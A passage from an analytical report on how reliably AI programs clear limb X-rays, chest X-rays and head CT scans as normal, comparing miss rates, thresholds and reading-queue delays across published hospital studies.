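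As in Wheeling, the rates also depend on what counts as a change. In Leipzig, only nine of the 50 corrections led to a substantial change of treatment. A minor correction can still bring a family back to hospital, if only for a new explanation or a few more days in a splint. Kolding-Vejle's rate is high partly because it includes changes of plan that had nothing to do with the X-ray.

Even with similar readers and patients, the rate can vary greatly depending on how it is counted. The Milan hospital audited its X-ray readings in 2016. In *Differences between orthopaedic evaluation and radiological reports of conventional radiographs*, Catapano, Albano and colleagues (2017) report that orthopaedists and radiologists disagreed on 337 of 13,561 patients (2.5%) whose X-rays an orthopaedist had read alone. Treatment changed for 147 of them (1.1%). By the autumn of 2024, still without AI, the hospital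 recalled 0.22% of patients and changed treatment for 0.065%, the latter about one seventeenth of the earlier rate.

The orthopaedists are unlikely to have improved that much. The newer count, like the one in Nijmegen, depends on staff filling in a form, and it implies a similarly doubtful sensitivity. Even if only one patient in five had a fracture, missing 16 among 13,813 patients would mean that the orthopaedists detected more than 99% of fractures. The register may also omit discrepancies that staff did not think warranted recalling the patient.

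The number of patients in the newer study is also odd, because it amounts to about 90 a night, whereas in 2016 the hospital imaged 53 emergency patients in a whole day. The department may have grown. But if the total includes daytime patients, whose X-rays a radiologist read straight away, the true recall rate at night was higher than 0.22%.

A hospital therefore cannot use 0.2% or 8% as a benchmark for its own recalls unless it follows the method that produced that figure. It is safer for the hospital to compare its own rates over time, with the same definition and a review of every image.

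### Every patient had seen a clinician

A large British trial should give a clearer answer about AI as an aid. Novak, Vaz and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*. Emergency departments and minor injury units in four NHS trusts use the AI tool RBfracture every other month for six months, and each group of sites is randomly assigned to start with it on or off. The trial began recruiting in January 2026 and aims for 45,000 patients. It is designed to detect a fall from 5.5% to 4.0% in the share of patients who have an unnecessary contact with the health service after a misread X-ray.

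The trial's outcome combines recalls and return visits for missed fractures with unnecessary fracture-clinic appointments for people without a fracture. A hospital considering sending AI-negative patients home will need separate figures for each, since AI could prevent many unnecessary appointments without changing the number of missed fractures. The people who write the final reports will also see the AI's marks, as in Milan. The statisticians plan to allow for what clinicians learn from the AI in one month and carry over into the next. Such carryover could also have narrowed the difference in Leipzig, where the study condition changed every day.

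Like the smaller studies, the trial compares clinicians with and without AI. A clinician who examines the patient can treat on suspicion, as happened in Nijmegen, so the rates in the table probably understate what would happen if patients were sent home on the AI's negative result alone.

In Leipzig, 0.4% of the children assessed with AI had their treatment changed substantially the next day, but this figure does not measure how safe the AI would be on its own. Milvue's program had a sensitivity of 93.0%, so if it had judged all 667 children alone, it would have missed a fracture in about 21 of them, or 31 per 1,000. Deffaa and colleagues report that 4.4% of its negative answers were wrong, and consider it too inaccurate to work without a doctor.

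## Stricter thresholds for calling limb and chest X-rays normal

When too many of a program's negative answers are wrong, as in Leipzig, a hospital can keep the program and lower the threshold so that it clears fewer patients. If the threshold falls from 50% to 20%, patients whose X-rays scored in between now stay. Most of them are uninjured and wait unnecessarily, but a few have a fracture that the program scored at, say, 35%.

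Each further cut to the threshold tends to catch fewer fractures for the same number of people kept waiting, because the lowest-scoring X-rays are nearly all normal. If the program can't detect any sign of a fracture, it will score the X-ray close to zero and clear it at any threshold a hospital could use.

### Ordinary settings in Kettering

*From subtle breaks to missed diagnoses* (Al Hajaj, Soliman and colleagues, 2026) compared RBfracture's answers at its ordinary settings with the radiologists' reports on 2,054 limb X-rays from early 2024 at Kettering General Hospital in England. The program missed 54 of 563 fractures (9.6%), and 3.6% of its 1,487 negative answers were wrong. That is close to the 3.3% calculated for BoneView at Bærum. In Budapest, Gurabi and colleagues found a fracture in 3.2% of the patients whom BoneView alone would have cleared. At ordinary settings, then, about one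 negative answer in 30 was wrong at hospitals where between a quarter and two fifths of the patients were injured.

The vendor chooses the "ordinary" threshold, however. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* reports a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 90.3% for Rayvolve, 75.6% and 92.3% for BoneView, and 60.9% and 93.6% for RBfracture. The programs that found more fractures also raised more false alarms, as would be expected if the vendors had set different thresholds. The article also gives each program's AUC, which normally summarises accuracy across all thresholds. But these AUCs equal the average of sensitivity and specificity at a single threshold, so they can't show whether RBfracture was less able to distinguish fractures or just set to raise fewer alarms.

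In Kettering, 50 of the 54 missed fractures were subtle or barely displaced, and most were in the wrist, hand or ankle. A stricter threshold would probably have caught some of them, but the paper does not give their AI scores. Of the 54 patients, 33 went to a fracture clinic, eight had a CT or MRI scan, ten went home with simple treatment and three were admitted to hospital. Al Hajaj and colleagues report that some needed surgery but do not say how many.

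They conclude that the misses mattered more to patients than the false alarms, but their figures for the two groups look similar. Of the 58 patients with a false alarm, 31 went to a fracture clinic and six were admitted to hospital. Some patients in both groups may have been admitted for another reason, such as frailty after a fall. The three admissions after missed fractures among 1,487 negative AI results, or two per 1,000, may therefore overstate how often the missed fracture itself required admission.

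### A category for the surest negatives

*Retrospective Evaluation of an AI System to Classify Negative Musculoskeletal Trauma Radiographs*, a preprint from November 2025, describes a program that sorts its negative results into two groups. Most are plain negatives, and those it scores as safest are labelled "very high confidence". The idea is to send patients home on the AI's answer only if their results are in the second group.

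The researchers sampled 2,962 examinations from more than 1,000 clinical sites in two countries. Medically trained people classified each one, and where they disagreed with the original radiology report, another professional decided. Of these examinations, 1,026 showed an injury. The program classified 818 as very confident negatives, and 21 of those patients had an injury.

The abstract reports the 21 misses as 0.7% of all examinations and 2.0% of those with an injury. The miss rate among the very confident negatives is higher, at 2.6% (21 of 818), or about one patient in 39. With so few misses, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.7% to 3.9%.

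This is only slightly better than the 3.6% in Kettering, but a larger share of the preprint's patients were injured, which raises the miss rate among negatives at any threshold. The table therefore applies Kettering's sensitivity and specificity to the preprint's mix of patients.

| Per 1,000 patients, 346 of them injured | Ordinary threshold, as in Kettering | "Very high confidence" only |
|---|---|---|
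| Patients cleared | 662 | 276 |
| Injured patients among them | 33 | 7 |
| Miss rate among negatives | 5.0% | 2.6% |

The strict category roughly halves the risk of a missed injury for each patient sent home. The number of missed injuries falls by almost four fifths, because far fewer people go home. About 26 of the 386 patients who would go home only under the ordinary threshold are injured, so a hospital using the strict category would keep about 14 uninjured people waiting for each additional injury it caught. These figures are rough because they compare two sets of X-rays and probably two different programs.

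At the same setting, fewer of the very confident negatives would be wrong in a clinic where a smaller proportion of patients had injuries. If one patient in ten had an injury, about one in 180 of these negatives would be wrong.

### Would the missed injuries have mattered?

According to the abstract, the majority of the 21 misses would have had no clinical consequence if corrected at routine follow-up the next day, and none was clearly high-risk. A majority could be as few as 11, so up to ten patients, or 1.2% of those cleared, could have been worse off even with a next-day correction. Finding no clearly high-risk miss among 818 patients is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about four per 1,000.

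The abstract doesn't identify who made these judgements or state whether they knew what had happened to the patients. It also doesn't name the program, its developer or the authors' employers. If the developer's staff reviewed the cases, they had an interest in finding the misses harmless. If they also chose the cut-off using the same examinations, the 2.6% is probably too low. The claim that the misses did little harm is plausible, but it rests on opinions about 21 X-rays. Someone outside the company would need to test it by repeating the review with records of the patients' treatment.

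It also depends on a next-day correction, which neither Vestfold's nor North Denmark's rules guarantee.

The preprint also claims that the program performs as well as current care or better. ISRCTN's *Medical utility of artificial intelligence for fracture detection in the emergency department* (2026), the registration of a British trial, estimates that 3.7% to 8.7% of suspected fractures in the UK are misdiagnosed. Both 0.7% and 2.6% are lower, but the British range covers all patients, including those with hard-to-read X-rays, whereas the program gave its confident answer only for the quarter of patients whose X-rays were easiest for it to classify. Emergency doctors would also make fewer mistakes if they could choose their patients this way. A fair comparison would measure how many injuries the doctors missed in the same 818 people.

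Some injuries need more than a general threshold. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI comparable to radiologists in detecting foot fractures* (2026) reports that an AI detected 65.4% of Lisfranc fractures, while radiologists detected 80.8%. These fractures affect the middle of the foot and can cause lasting pain and arthritis. The percentages are consistent with 17 and 21 of 26 fractures, too few to establish a real difference. Still, a hospital could reasonably set a stricter threshold for feet, or keep every patient whose midfoot hurts when a doctor presses on it. The second option is safer because radiologists, who would do the over-read, also missed about a fifth of these fractures.

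### How far a chest program can be trusted to find nothing

A chest X-ray shows the lungs, the heart, the large vessels and many bones, so a program has far more to rule out than on a wrist X-ray. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested how strict a program would have to be. The study used chest X-rays of 1,961 adults from four Danish hospitals in January 2020. Two chest radiologists labelled 730 unremarkable, meaning normal apart from a predefined set of harmless findings, and 1,231 remarkable. The researchers then varied the threshold of a commercial program that its maker had not intended for this use.

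| Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | Unremarkable X-rays cleared (specificity) | Remarkable X-rays missed (calculated) | Miss rate among negatives (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | about 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | about 12 | 3% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | about 25 | 6% |

Relaxing the threshold from 99.9% to 99.0% sensitivity clears 165 more unremarkable X-rays and adds about 11 misses. Relaxing it further to 98.0% is a poor exchange because it clears only 41 more and adds about 12 misses. Almost one in four of the extra patients cleared would have a finding. Yet RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) quotes Plesner's estimate that AI could report more than 20% of all chest X-rays by itself. Only the loosest of the three thresholds in the table clears that many.

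The same study gives a reason to hold AI to a higher standard than radiologists. Plesner and colleagues set the AI to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' original reports, 87.2%, so the AI and the reports each missed 158 remarkable X-rays. A chest radiologist then graded the misses without knowing which were the AI's. A miss was "critical" if the radiologist would phone the referring doctor at once, check whether the doctor had already acted, or state in the report that the patient needed follow-up imaging. The AI had 27 critical misses and the reports had 14. The researchers attribute the difference to radiologists reading images with the patient's situation in mind, which the AI does not do.

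The AI had as few critical misses as the radiologists, 14, only when its sensitivity was set to 95.4%. At that setting it would have missed about 57 abnormal X-rays in all. The stricter setting cut total misses by nearly two thirds but critical misses by only half, so a hospital that sees only the overall sensitivity could overestimate how much safety it has gained.

Two patients in the study show that a stricter threshold can prevent some misses but not others. A 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The AI missed it at 98.0% sensitivity but not at the two stricter settings, and the radiologist had sent her for a CT. A 49-year-old woman had a faintly visible rib fracture that the AI missed at all three settings and the radiologist also missed in the report.

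### The Dutch test and the meaning of "normal"

In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues tested a different program, Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. Three chest radiologists had graded every X-ray. The program scores ten abnormalities separately, and the researchers used the highest score to decide whether an X-ray was normal. They compared the vendor's recommended threshold for that score with a stricter one.

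| X-rays the program called normal | Vendor's threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 442 | 254 |
| Irrelevant finding, such as a medical device | 202 | 45 |
| Relevant finding, such as an enlarged heart | 81 | 11 |
| Urgent finding, such as a mass or fluid around the lung | 28 | 4 |
| Critical finding, such as a pneumothorax | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 753 | 314 |

At the stricter threshold, 19% of the program's negative answers were wrong if every finding counts, 4.8% if only relevant or more serious ones do, and 1.3% if only urgent and critical ones do. The hospitals' doctors would have to agree on a definition of "normal" before choosing a threshold. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that there is no general consensus on one. Scarring that is expected in an old patient with lung disease might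 be alarming in a young one.

The vendor had designed the recommended threshold to point out abnormalities to a radiologist. If it had been used to clear patients, it would have missed 28 urgent findings, seven times as many as the stricter threshold, while clearing 2.4 times as many X-rays. The absence of missed critical findings is only limited reassurance, because just 19 of the 1,670 X-rays had a critical finding. A program that misses one in ten critical findings would still have about a 14% chance of missing none of the 19.

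The four urgent misses at the stricter setting varied in seriousness. One was a nodule that CT showed to be a lymph node, another was suspected minor scarring after tuberculosis, and the third was a small patch of possible pneumonia that no CT had confirmed. The fourth was a CT-confirmed mass at the root of the lung. Schalekamp and colleagues suspect that the program missed it because it looks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. If so, the mass was outside the program's list of findings, and a stricter threshold can't be relied on to catch such cases.

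They call the stricter threshold clinically acceptable and estimate that it would remove 15% of the X-rays from the radiologists' workload. But they derived the threshold from the same X-rays they tested it on, which usually makes results look better than they would on new X-rays, and they did not check it at another hospital.

### Results from hospitals' daily work

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test that did not select old cases. Five hospital sites in the British National Health Service (NHS) ran the program Annalise CXR in shadow mode for a year. It processed 63,083 chest X-rays and called 12,422 of them normal. Expert reviewers identified 31 clinically significant misses.

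The abstract gives the rate of significant misses as 0.05%, but that is a share of all 63,083 X-rays. Among the X-rays that the program called normal, the rate was 0.25%, or one in 400. This is still low, and far better supported than the Danish and Dutch figures. However, it counts only misses that the experts judged significant. The experts reviewed disagreements between the program and the radiologists' reports, so the 31 significant misses would not include a cancer that both overlooked.

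Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023) counted errors the same way in an earlier NHS audit, *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*. A program labelled 20% of the X-rays requested by GPs "high confidence normal". It was wrong about 36 of these, which is 0.77% of all the X-rays but about 4% of those it cleared. The auditing radiologists considered none of the 36 clinically significant.

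Patients in emergency departments are sicker than those whom GPs refer, so a strict program clears fewer of them. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, an earlier Danish study found that AI could correctly clear 11.6% of outpatients' chest X-rays, but only about 6% in a group that included emergency patients. The program's sensitivity in that study was 99.1%, but Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* that 10 of its 130 negative answers (7.7%) were wrong. The error rate was this high because more than 70% of the patients had an abnormal X-ray.

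Vasilev and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and concluded that AI is ready to sort chest X-rays without a radiologist, but their evidence is weak for emergency care. Only two of the studies were prospective. The three largest, including one by the reviewers themselves, each used more than half a million X-rays from screening the general population or visa applicants. The review also says the Dutch program sorted 53% of the X-rays, but it cleared 53% of the normal ones and 19% of all X-rays. The review's average for the share of X-rays that AI can handle is therefore not a safe basis for planning.

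Jorge Treviño Soruco presented a Spanish deployment in emergency care at a radiology congress in May 2026. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *SERAM 2026* (2026), a regional hospital first compared the program with a radiologist of more than 20 years' experience on 1,000 emergency chest X-rays. The two agreed in 99.9% of cases where the program found no pneumothorax and in 98.3% of cases where it found no fluid around the lung. The pneumothorax figure would be high for almost any program because the condition is rare. For lung nodules and masses in the central chest, the program gave many uncertain answers, and its positive answers were less often right.

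The Spanish researchers insist that an uncertain AI result should alert a radiologist and must not count as negative. Under its night rule for limb X-rays, however, Vestfold sends patients with uncertain results home.

After the hospital introduced the program, 4.2% of chest X-rays led to a referral to a lung specialist in the last five months of 2025, down from 5.5% in the same months of 2024. The share of patients who had a chest CT barely changed. Fewer referrals could mean that the AI spared people needless appointments or that it wrongly reassured doctors. To find out which, the hospital would need to follow the patients who were not referred. It did compare the AI's findings with later CT scans in 102 patients, and they agreed in 85. But doctors had a reason to order those scans, so we can infer little from this group about people who went home after a negative AI result. The report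 gives no overall miss rate for those people.

### Why a missed lung cancer is a different risk

If the AI and the radiologist both miss a broken wrist, the patient will often return within a week or two because it still hurts, and a doctor can examine the hand again. The delay does harm from the first day, but the pain limits how long the delay lasts. A patient with an early lung cancer may have come in for a bruised rib or a cough that then clears up. Nothing prompts a return visit, and a normal result gives the GP a reason not to look further. HSIB, which investigated patient safety in England, warned of this false reassurance and put the share of lung cancers missed on chest X-rays at about one in five.

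*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial that helps separate the effect of reading an X-ray late from the effect of missing something on it. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the program qXR moved suspicious X-rays to the top of the reading queue. This cut the median wait for a report from 47 to 34 hours, but the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the reordering and 46 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The result supports the earlier argument that a delay of a day or two makes little difference for a nodule, provided that somebody eventually reads the X-ray correctly.

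Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 of the trial's patients. The AI had called the X-rays of 55 of them normal.

| Patients later diagnosed with lung cancer | Number | Median time from X-ray to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| AI and human reader both reported something abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Only the human reader did | 22 | 50 days |
| Only the AI did | 53 | 106 days |
| Neither did | 33 | 177 days |

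Compared with cases where both the AI and the human reader flagged the X-ray, diagnosis came only 12 days later when the reader corrected the AI's negative answer, but more than four months later when neither flagged it. Some of the longer delay may be due to the disease itself, because a tumour too small to see on an X-ray may also take longer to cause symptoms, and some of the 33 X-rays may not have shown a visible cancer.

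The human readers flagged only 22 of the 55 X-rays, or two in five. At Vestre Viken, by one estimate, radiologists would find at least four in five of the limb injuries that BoneView missed. The over-read is therefore probably a weaker safeguard for lung cancer than for fractures. The readers in the trial could see the AI's answer, which may have discouraged them from searching further, and emergency patients may differ from those GPs refer. But the comparison suggests that hospitals need a stricter threshold for chests than for limbs, because radiologists will later catch a smaller share of what the AI misses on chest X-rays.

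A deadline of a few days therefore matters more for limb fractures than for possible cancers, where the greater danger is that the over-read never happens, as in Portsmouth.

### Reports that no radiologist checks

When AI reports a scan as normal fully automatically, no radiologist reads it afterwards. Oxipit, the maker of ChestLink, was the first company to get a CE mark for such reports on chest X-rays. Nash and colleagues say these reports are currently illegal in the UK because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off every report. But they think products like Oxipit's could shorten reporting delays there in the near term, once the law and the arrangements for checking errors are in place. The public seems less keen. In a Royal College of Radiologists survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported its autonomous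 use.

If the hospitals in the trial had issued the AI's normal answers as final reports, the 22 patients whom only a human reader flagged would have gone unflagged, in addition to the 33 whom nobody flagged. A stricter threshold would presumably reduce both numbers, but Woznitza and colleagues did not test one, and qXR was sold as an aid to radiologists, not as a replacement.

No threshold can prevent the loss of another part of a radiologist's report, the advice to the referring doctor on what to do next. This advice depends on the patient as much as on the image. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may still need a CT when the chest X-ray is normal.

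## Head CT: missed findings and longer waits for AI-negative scans

Bleeding inside the skull can kill a patient the same night, whereas a missed lung cancer does its damage over months. According to *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (2021), half of the deaths from such bleeding occur within 24 hours, and a bleed can expand in the first few hours. In that time, doctors can operate, reverse a blood-thinning drug or lower the patient's blood pressure. They can also close a burst aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall) before a second bleed, which is often fatal. Patients who go home after a false negative get none of this treatment and, if they are on a blood thinner, may take the next dose.

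A wrong negative can also lead doctors to give a harmful treatment. Most strokes come from a blocked artery, and a drug can dissolve the clot, but doctors must first rule out bleeding, which the drug would make worse. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) ran Aidoc's program in shadow mode on 2,153 emergency head CTs in Geneva (*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*). In 761 of these cases, doctors mainly suspected a blocked artery. About 68 of those scans showed a bleed, and the program missed about four (calculated from the study's percentages). Not all four patients would have qualified for the drug, but relying on the program could have killed any who did.

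### What "no bleed detected" leaves open

*Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2023) found 16 studies that adequately tested AI on first-line brain scans. Most of them tested programs that looked for bleeding on CT. Recent strokes and skull fractures were separate targets, and the developer Qure.ai trained one model for bleeding and another for fractures. There were enough comparable studies to pool the results only for bleeding.

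A program that looks only for bleeding can therefore correctly report none in a patient with a stroke, a tumour or a broken skull. In Geneva, about 690 of the 761 patients with a suspected blocked artery had no bleed. A correct negative result did not tell their doctors whether they had had a stroke, which was the main reason for the scan. Even a radiologist often cannot see a fresh stroke on a plain CT.

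An accuracy figure can be a poor measure of what matters to a patient with a tumour. Of the program's roughly 100 false alarms in Geneva, 16 were dense masses inside the skull. They counted as errors because they were not blood, although a radiologist would have wanted to see those scans soon. The program's specificity would have been higher if it had ignored them.

### How many bleeds the programs miss

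In November 2019, the university hospital in Basel began using an Aidoc program that checks head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. In *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images*, Seyam, Weikert and colleagues (2022) compared its results with the final reports on 3,017 patients. The program detected 87.2% of all bleeds, but only 74 of 107 (69.2%) subdural bleeds, which lie between the brain and its tough outer covering. It detected 36 of 45 (80%) subarachnoid bleeds, which lie in the fluid-filled space around the brain and sometimes come from a burst aneurysm. Seyam and colleagues warned that the program could give staff a "false sense of security".

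Two studies from 2026 give newer figures. The Geneva study compared the program with the radiology trainees who read the scans first. In Würzburg, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) tested a Siemens Healthineers prototype on 2,960 head CTs from 2020 to 2022 (*Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*).

| | Bleeds detected | Miss rate among negatives |
|---|---|---|
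| Basel, AI | 87.2% | 2.2% |
| Geneva, AI | 84.0% | 3.0% |
| Geneva, trainees | 96.4% | 0.7% |
| Würzburg, AI | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| Würzburg, radiologists' reports | 95.2% | 0.6% |

Geneva's 3.0% is about the same as the miss rate among negatives for limb fractures at Bærum and Kettering, but a missed bleed is far more dangerous. The 3.0% is also an average over patients with very different risks. The program detected 94.1% of the bleeds when doctors mainly suspected a blocked artery, but it was least reliable when they mainly suspected bleeding, detecting only 80.6%. In this group, about 48 of some 980 negative answers were wrong, or one in 20 (calculated).

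The type of bleed also matters. The table adds pooled results for commercial programs from the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025).

| Bleeds detected, by type | Basel, AI | Geneva, AI | Geneva, trainees | Commercial AI, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdural | 69.2% | 58.5% | 95.4% | 83.5% |
| Subarachnoid | 80.0% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 83.6% |
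| Epidural (between the skull and the brain's covering) | not given | 87.5% | 100% | 84.5% |
| Within the brain | not given | 87.9% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Several types at once | 98.6% | 97.7% | 98.5% | not given |

In Geneva, only eight patients had an epidural bleed alone, and the program missed one, which gives its 87.5% detection rate. Its 58.5% rate for subdural bleeds is more reliable because it is based on 65 cases, of which it missed 27.

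The program missed many bleeds because they were small. Of the 53 it missed in Geneva, 27 were 2 to 5 mm in diameter or thickness. They included 19 fresh subdural bleeds, mostly along the folds of membrane that divide the brain. Another eight were older subdural bleeds, which are less bright on CT and so harder to distinguish from the brain. The program also mistook thickened membrane for blood 35 times, so setting it to flag more scans would probably catch more of the thin bleeds but also cause more of these false alarms.

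The program detected 95.2% of cases with bleeding in several places, which gave it more than one chance to find a bleed. With bleeding in one place it detected 69.2%, compared with 93.7% for the trainees. A hospital should give more weight to the 69.2% figure when deciding whether to send patients home, because someone with a single thin bleed after a fall may have only a headache, while someone with widespread bleeding is usually too ill to leave.

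Even a small bleed can be dangerous. A thin subdural bleed often needs only observation, but it can grow, especially in an older patient on blood thinners. In Basel, all the missed subarachnoid bleeds were in the grooves on the brain's surface, a pattern that usually has a cause other than an aneurysm. One of the bleeds missed in Geneva was at the base of the brain, where blood from a burst aneurysm can collect. Pedrini and colleagues did not follow the patients, so we can't tell from their study how many of the 53 would have been harmed by a delay.

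Würzburg's better result probably reflects better software, at least in part. Tombach and colleagues ran 996 scans through both versions of the Siemens program, and the older version missed 23 of 103 bleeds while the newer version missed 12. Geneva used version 1.0 of Aidoc's program, and a later version might do better there too. The choice of scans also matters. Although all the scans came from one hospital, the newer Siemens version detected 88.3% of the bleeds in those 996 scans and 96.2% in the remaining 1,964 (calculated). Tombach and colleagues suggest treating any answer with a confidence score below 60% as positive, so that a person looks at the scan.

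Whether a program outperforms the human reader depends partly on who that reader is. In *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2024), Cody Savage's team at the University of Alabama at Birmingham studied 9,954 head CTs from 2021, read by emergency radiologists and neuroradiologists. Working alone, these specialists did better than Aidoc's program alone. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* reports that their accuracy was 99.5% before they had the program and 99.2% with it. Aidoc replied that the program served mainly as a safety net for rare misses and that it had since updated the software. By contrast, *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* (2023) found that another program detected 92% of bleeds, while general radiologists detected 88%.

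Neither result establishes how well a current program would perform as the only reader at night. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) found that AI performed somewhat worse on night shifts, when a hospital would be most tempted to rely on it. A systematic review from June 2026, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage*, rates the overall certainty of the evidence as low, mainly because of patient selection and the variation in results between studies.

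### AI and radiologists miss different things

Northwell Health, a large American hospital network, tested another Aidoc program in shadow mode, one that looks for aneurysms on CT angiograms, scans in which injected dye makes the arteries visible. Specialists reviewed the cases in which the program and the radiologist disagreed. According to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026), the program detected 84.6% of the aneurysms on 3,856 scans and the radiologists detected 71.8%. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* adds that the program found 55 aneurysms missing from the radiologists' reports and missed 30 that the radiologists had reported. These figures imply 195 known cases.

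| | Radiologist reported it | Radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged it | 110 | 55 |
| AI did not flag it | 30 | unknown |

The specialists reviewed only cases where the program and the radiologists disagreed, so they could not count the aneurysms that both missed. The program found 110 of the 140 aneurysms that the radiologists reported, or 79%. If it also found 79% of those the radiologists overlooked, its 55 extra finds came from a total of about 70, and both missed about 15. The true number is probably higher, because tiny aneurysms are hard for both the program and radiologists to see.

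By this estimate, the radiologists found at most about two thirds of the aneurysms that the program missed (30 of 45). That share is lower than the estimated four in five for limb injuries at Vestre Viken, but higher than the two in five for lung cancer in the English trial. An aneurysm that has not bled can usually wait for a next-day reading, so the main danger is from the third that the radiologist would also miss.

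The program also raised 46 false alarms. Among inpatients, it found 18 extra aneurysms and raised seven false alarms. Among outpatients, it found only four extra aneurysms and raised more false alarms than that.

The pattern was similar for bleeds in Geneva, where the trainees missed 12 and the program flagged six of those, including a 12 mm bleed within the brain. Acting on a positive answer from either would have reduced the number missed to six but produced about 100 false alarms. Acting on the program alone would have missed 53 bleeds. In Würzburg the program found 12 bleeds that the radiologists had missed or left out of their reports. These are good reasons to run such a program alongside a radiologist. But if the radiologist reads the scan later, the hospital has no second reader during the hours when a missed bleed is most dangerous.

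### Why AI-negative scans wait longer

Many hospitals use AI programs to reorder the queue of head CTs waiting to be read. This doesn't add radiologists, so reading flagged patients' scans sooner makes other patients wait longer.

Suppose ten scans are waiting, and one radiologist needs ten minutes for each. The program flags the fourth, seventh and ninth, and misses a bleed on the second.

| Average wait before the radiologist opens the scan | In order of arrival | Flagged scans first |
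|---|---|---|
| Three flagged scans | 57 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The missed bleed | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Six other scans | 45 minutes | 63 minutes |
| All ten | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

The average over all ten patients stays the same, but the one with the missed bleed now waits four times as long. In a real queue, new scans keep arriving, and each flagged one goes ahead of those already waiting. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give formulas for this. The four researchers work for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. With one radiologist who finishes each scan before starting the next, and the same average reading time for every scan, their formulas reduce to

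average wait for AI-negative scans = average wait without AI ÷ (1 − share of the radiologist's time that AI-positive scans take).

If that radiologist is busy 80% of the time and needs ten minutes per scan on average, the average wait without AI is 40 minutes. Geneva's program flagged about 18% of scans, which would take up 14% of the radiologist's time. AI-positive scans would then wait nine minutes and AI-negative ones 47 minutes. On a night when the radiologist is busy 95% of the time, the average wait would be 190 minutes without AI. With AI, it would be 11 minutes for positive scans and 228 minutes for negative ones.

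With the stricter threshold considered in the previous section, fewer AI-negative scans would contain a bleed, but those that did would wait longer to be read. If the program flagged 40% of scans, the AI-negative ones on the ordinary night would wait 59 minutes. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) compared three services in routine use, and the one that detected the most bleeds also raised more false alarms.

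Mastrianni and colleagues also simulated patients with conditions the programs were not built to detect. In one simulation, a program checked for blocked brain arteries but not subdural bleeds. Waits for patients with blocked arteries fell the most when the program wrongly flagged about a fifth of the scans without a blockage. At that setting, patients with subdural bleeds waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without AI. With more false alarms, the extra delay grew to about 50 minutes. In another simulation, programs for blocked arteries and subdural bleeds lengthened the wait for patients with subarachnoid bleeds. A program can therefore delay an urgent diagnosis even when it makes no mistakes about the condition it was built to detect.

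Averages can also hide a few very long waits. For chest X-rays, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues warn in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020) that a false negative can end up at the bottom of the list and wait "extremely and dangerously long". A hospital can prevent this by setting a maximum wait, after which any scan moves to the top of the list regardless of the AI result.

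In a 2023 Australian poster, *Effect of Machine Learning Assisted Triage on CT Brain Report Turn-Around Time*, Ahmad, Ryan and colleagues measured the delay to patients further down the queue. They studied 4,880 out-of-hours head CTs from 21 emergency departments, three months before and three months after a reporting service began using AI to order its queue. The median time to a signed report fell from 27.6 to 16.4 minutes for scans the AI rated "critical", but rose from 26.8 to 34.4 minutes for those it rated "standard". Two years later, Mastrianni and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had quantified this delay.

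The program's developer, now called Harrison.ai, published the poster, and factors other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. But the extra 7.6 minutes for "standard" scans reflects poorly on the developer's own product, which makes the figure more believable. The slowest quarter of these scans took at least 63.1 minutes with AI and 60.6 without, so the longest waits grew little. The poster does not include the number of "standard" scans that contained a missed bleed.

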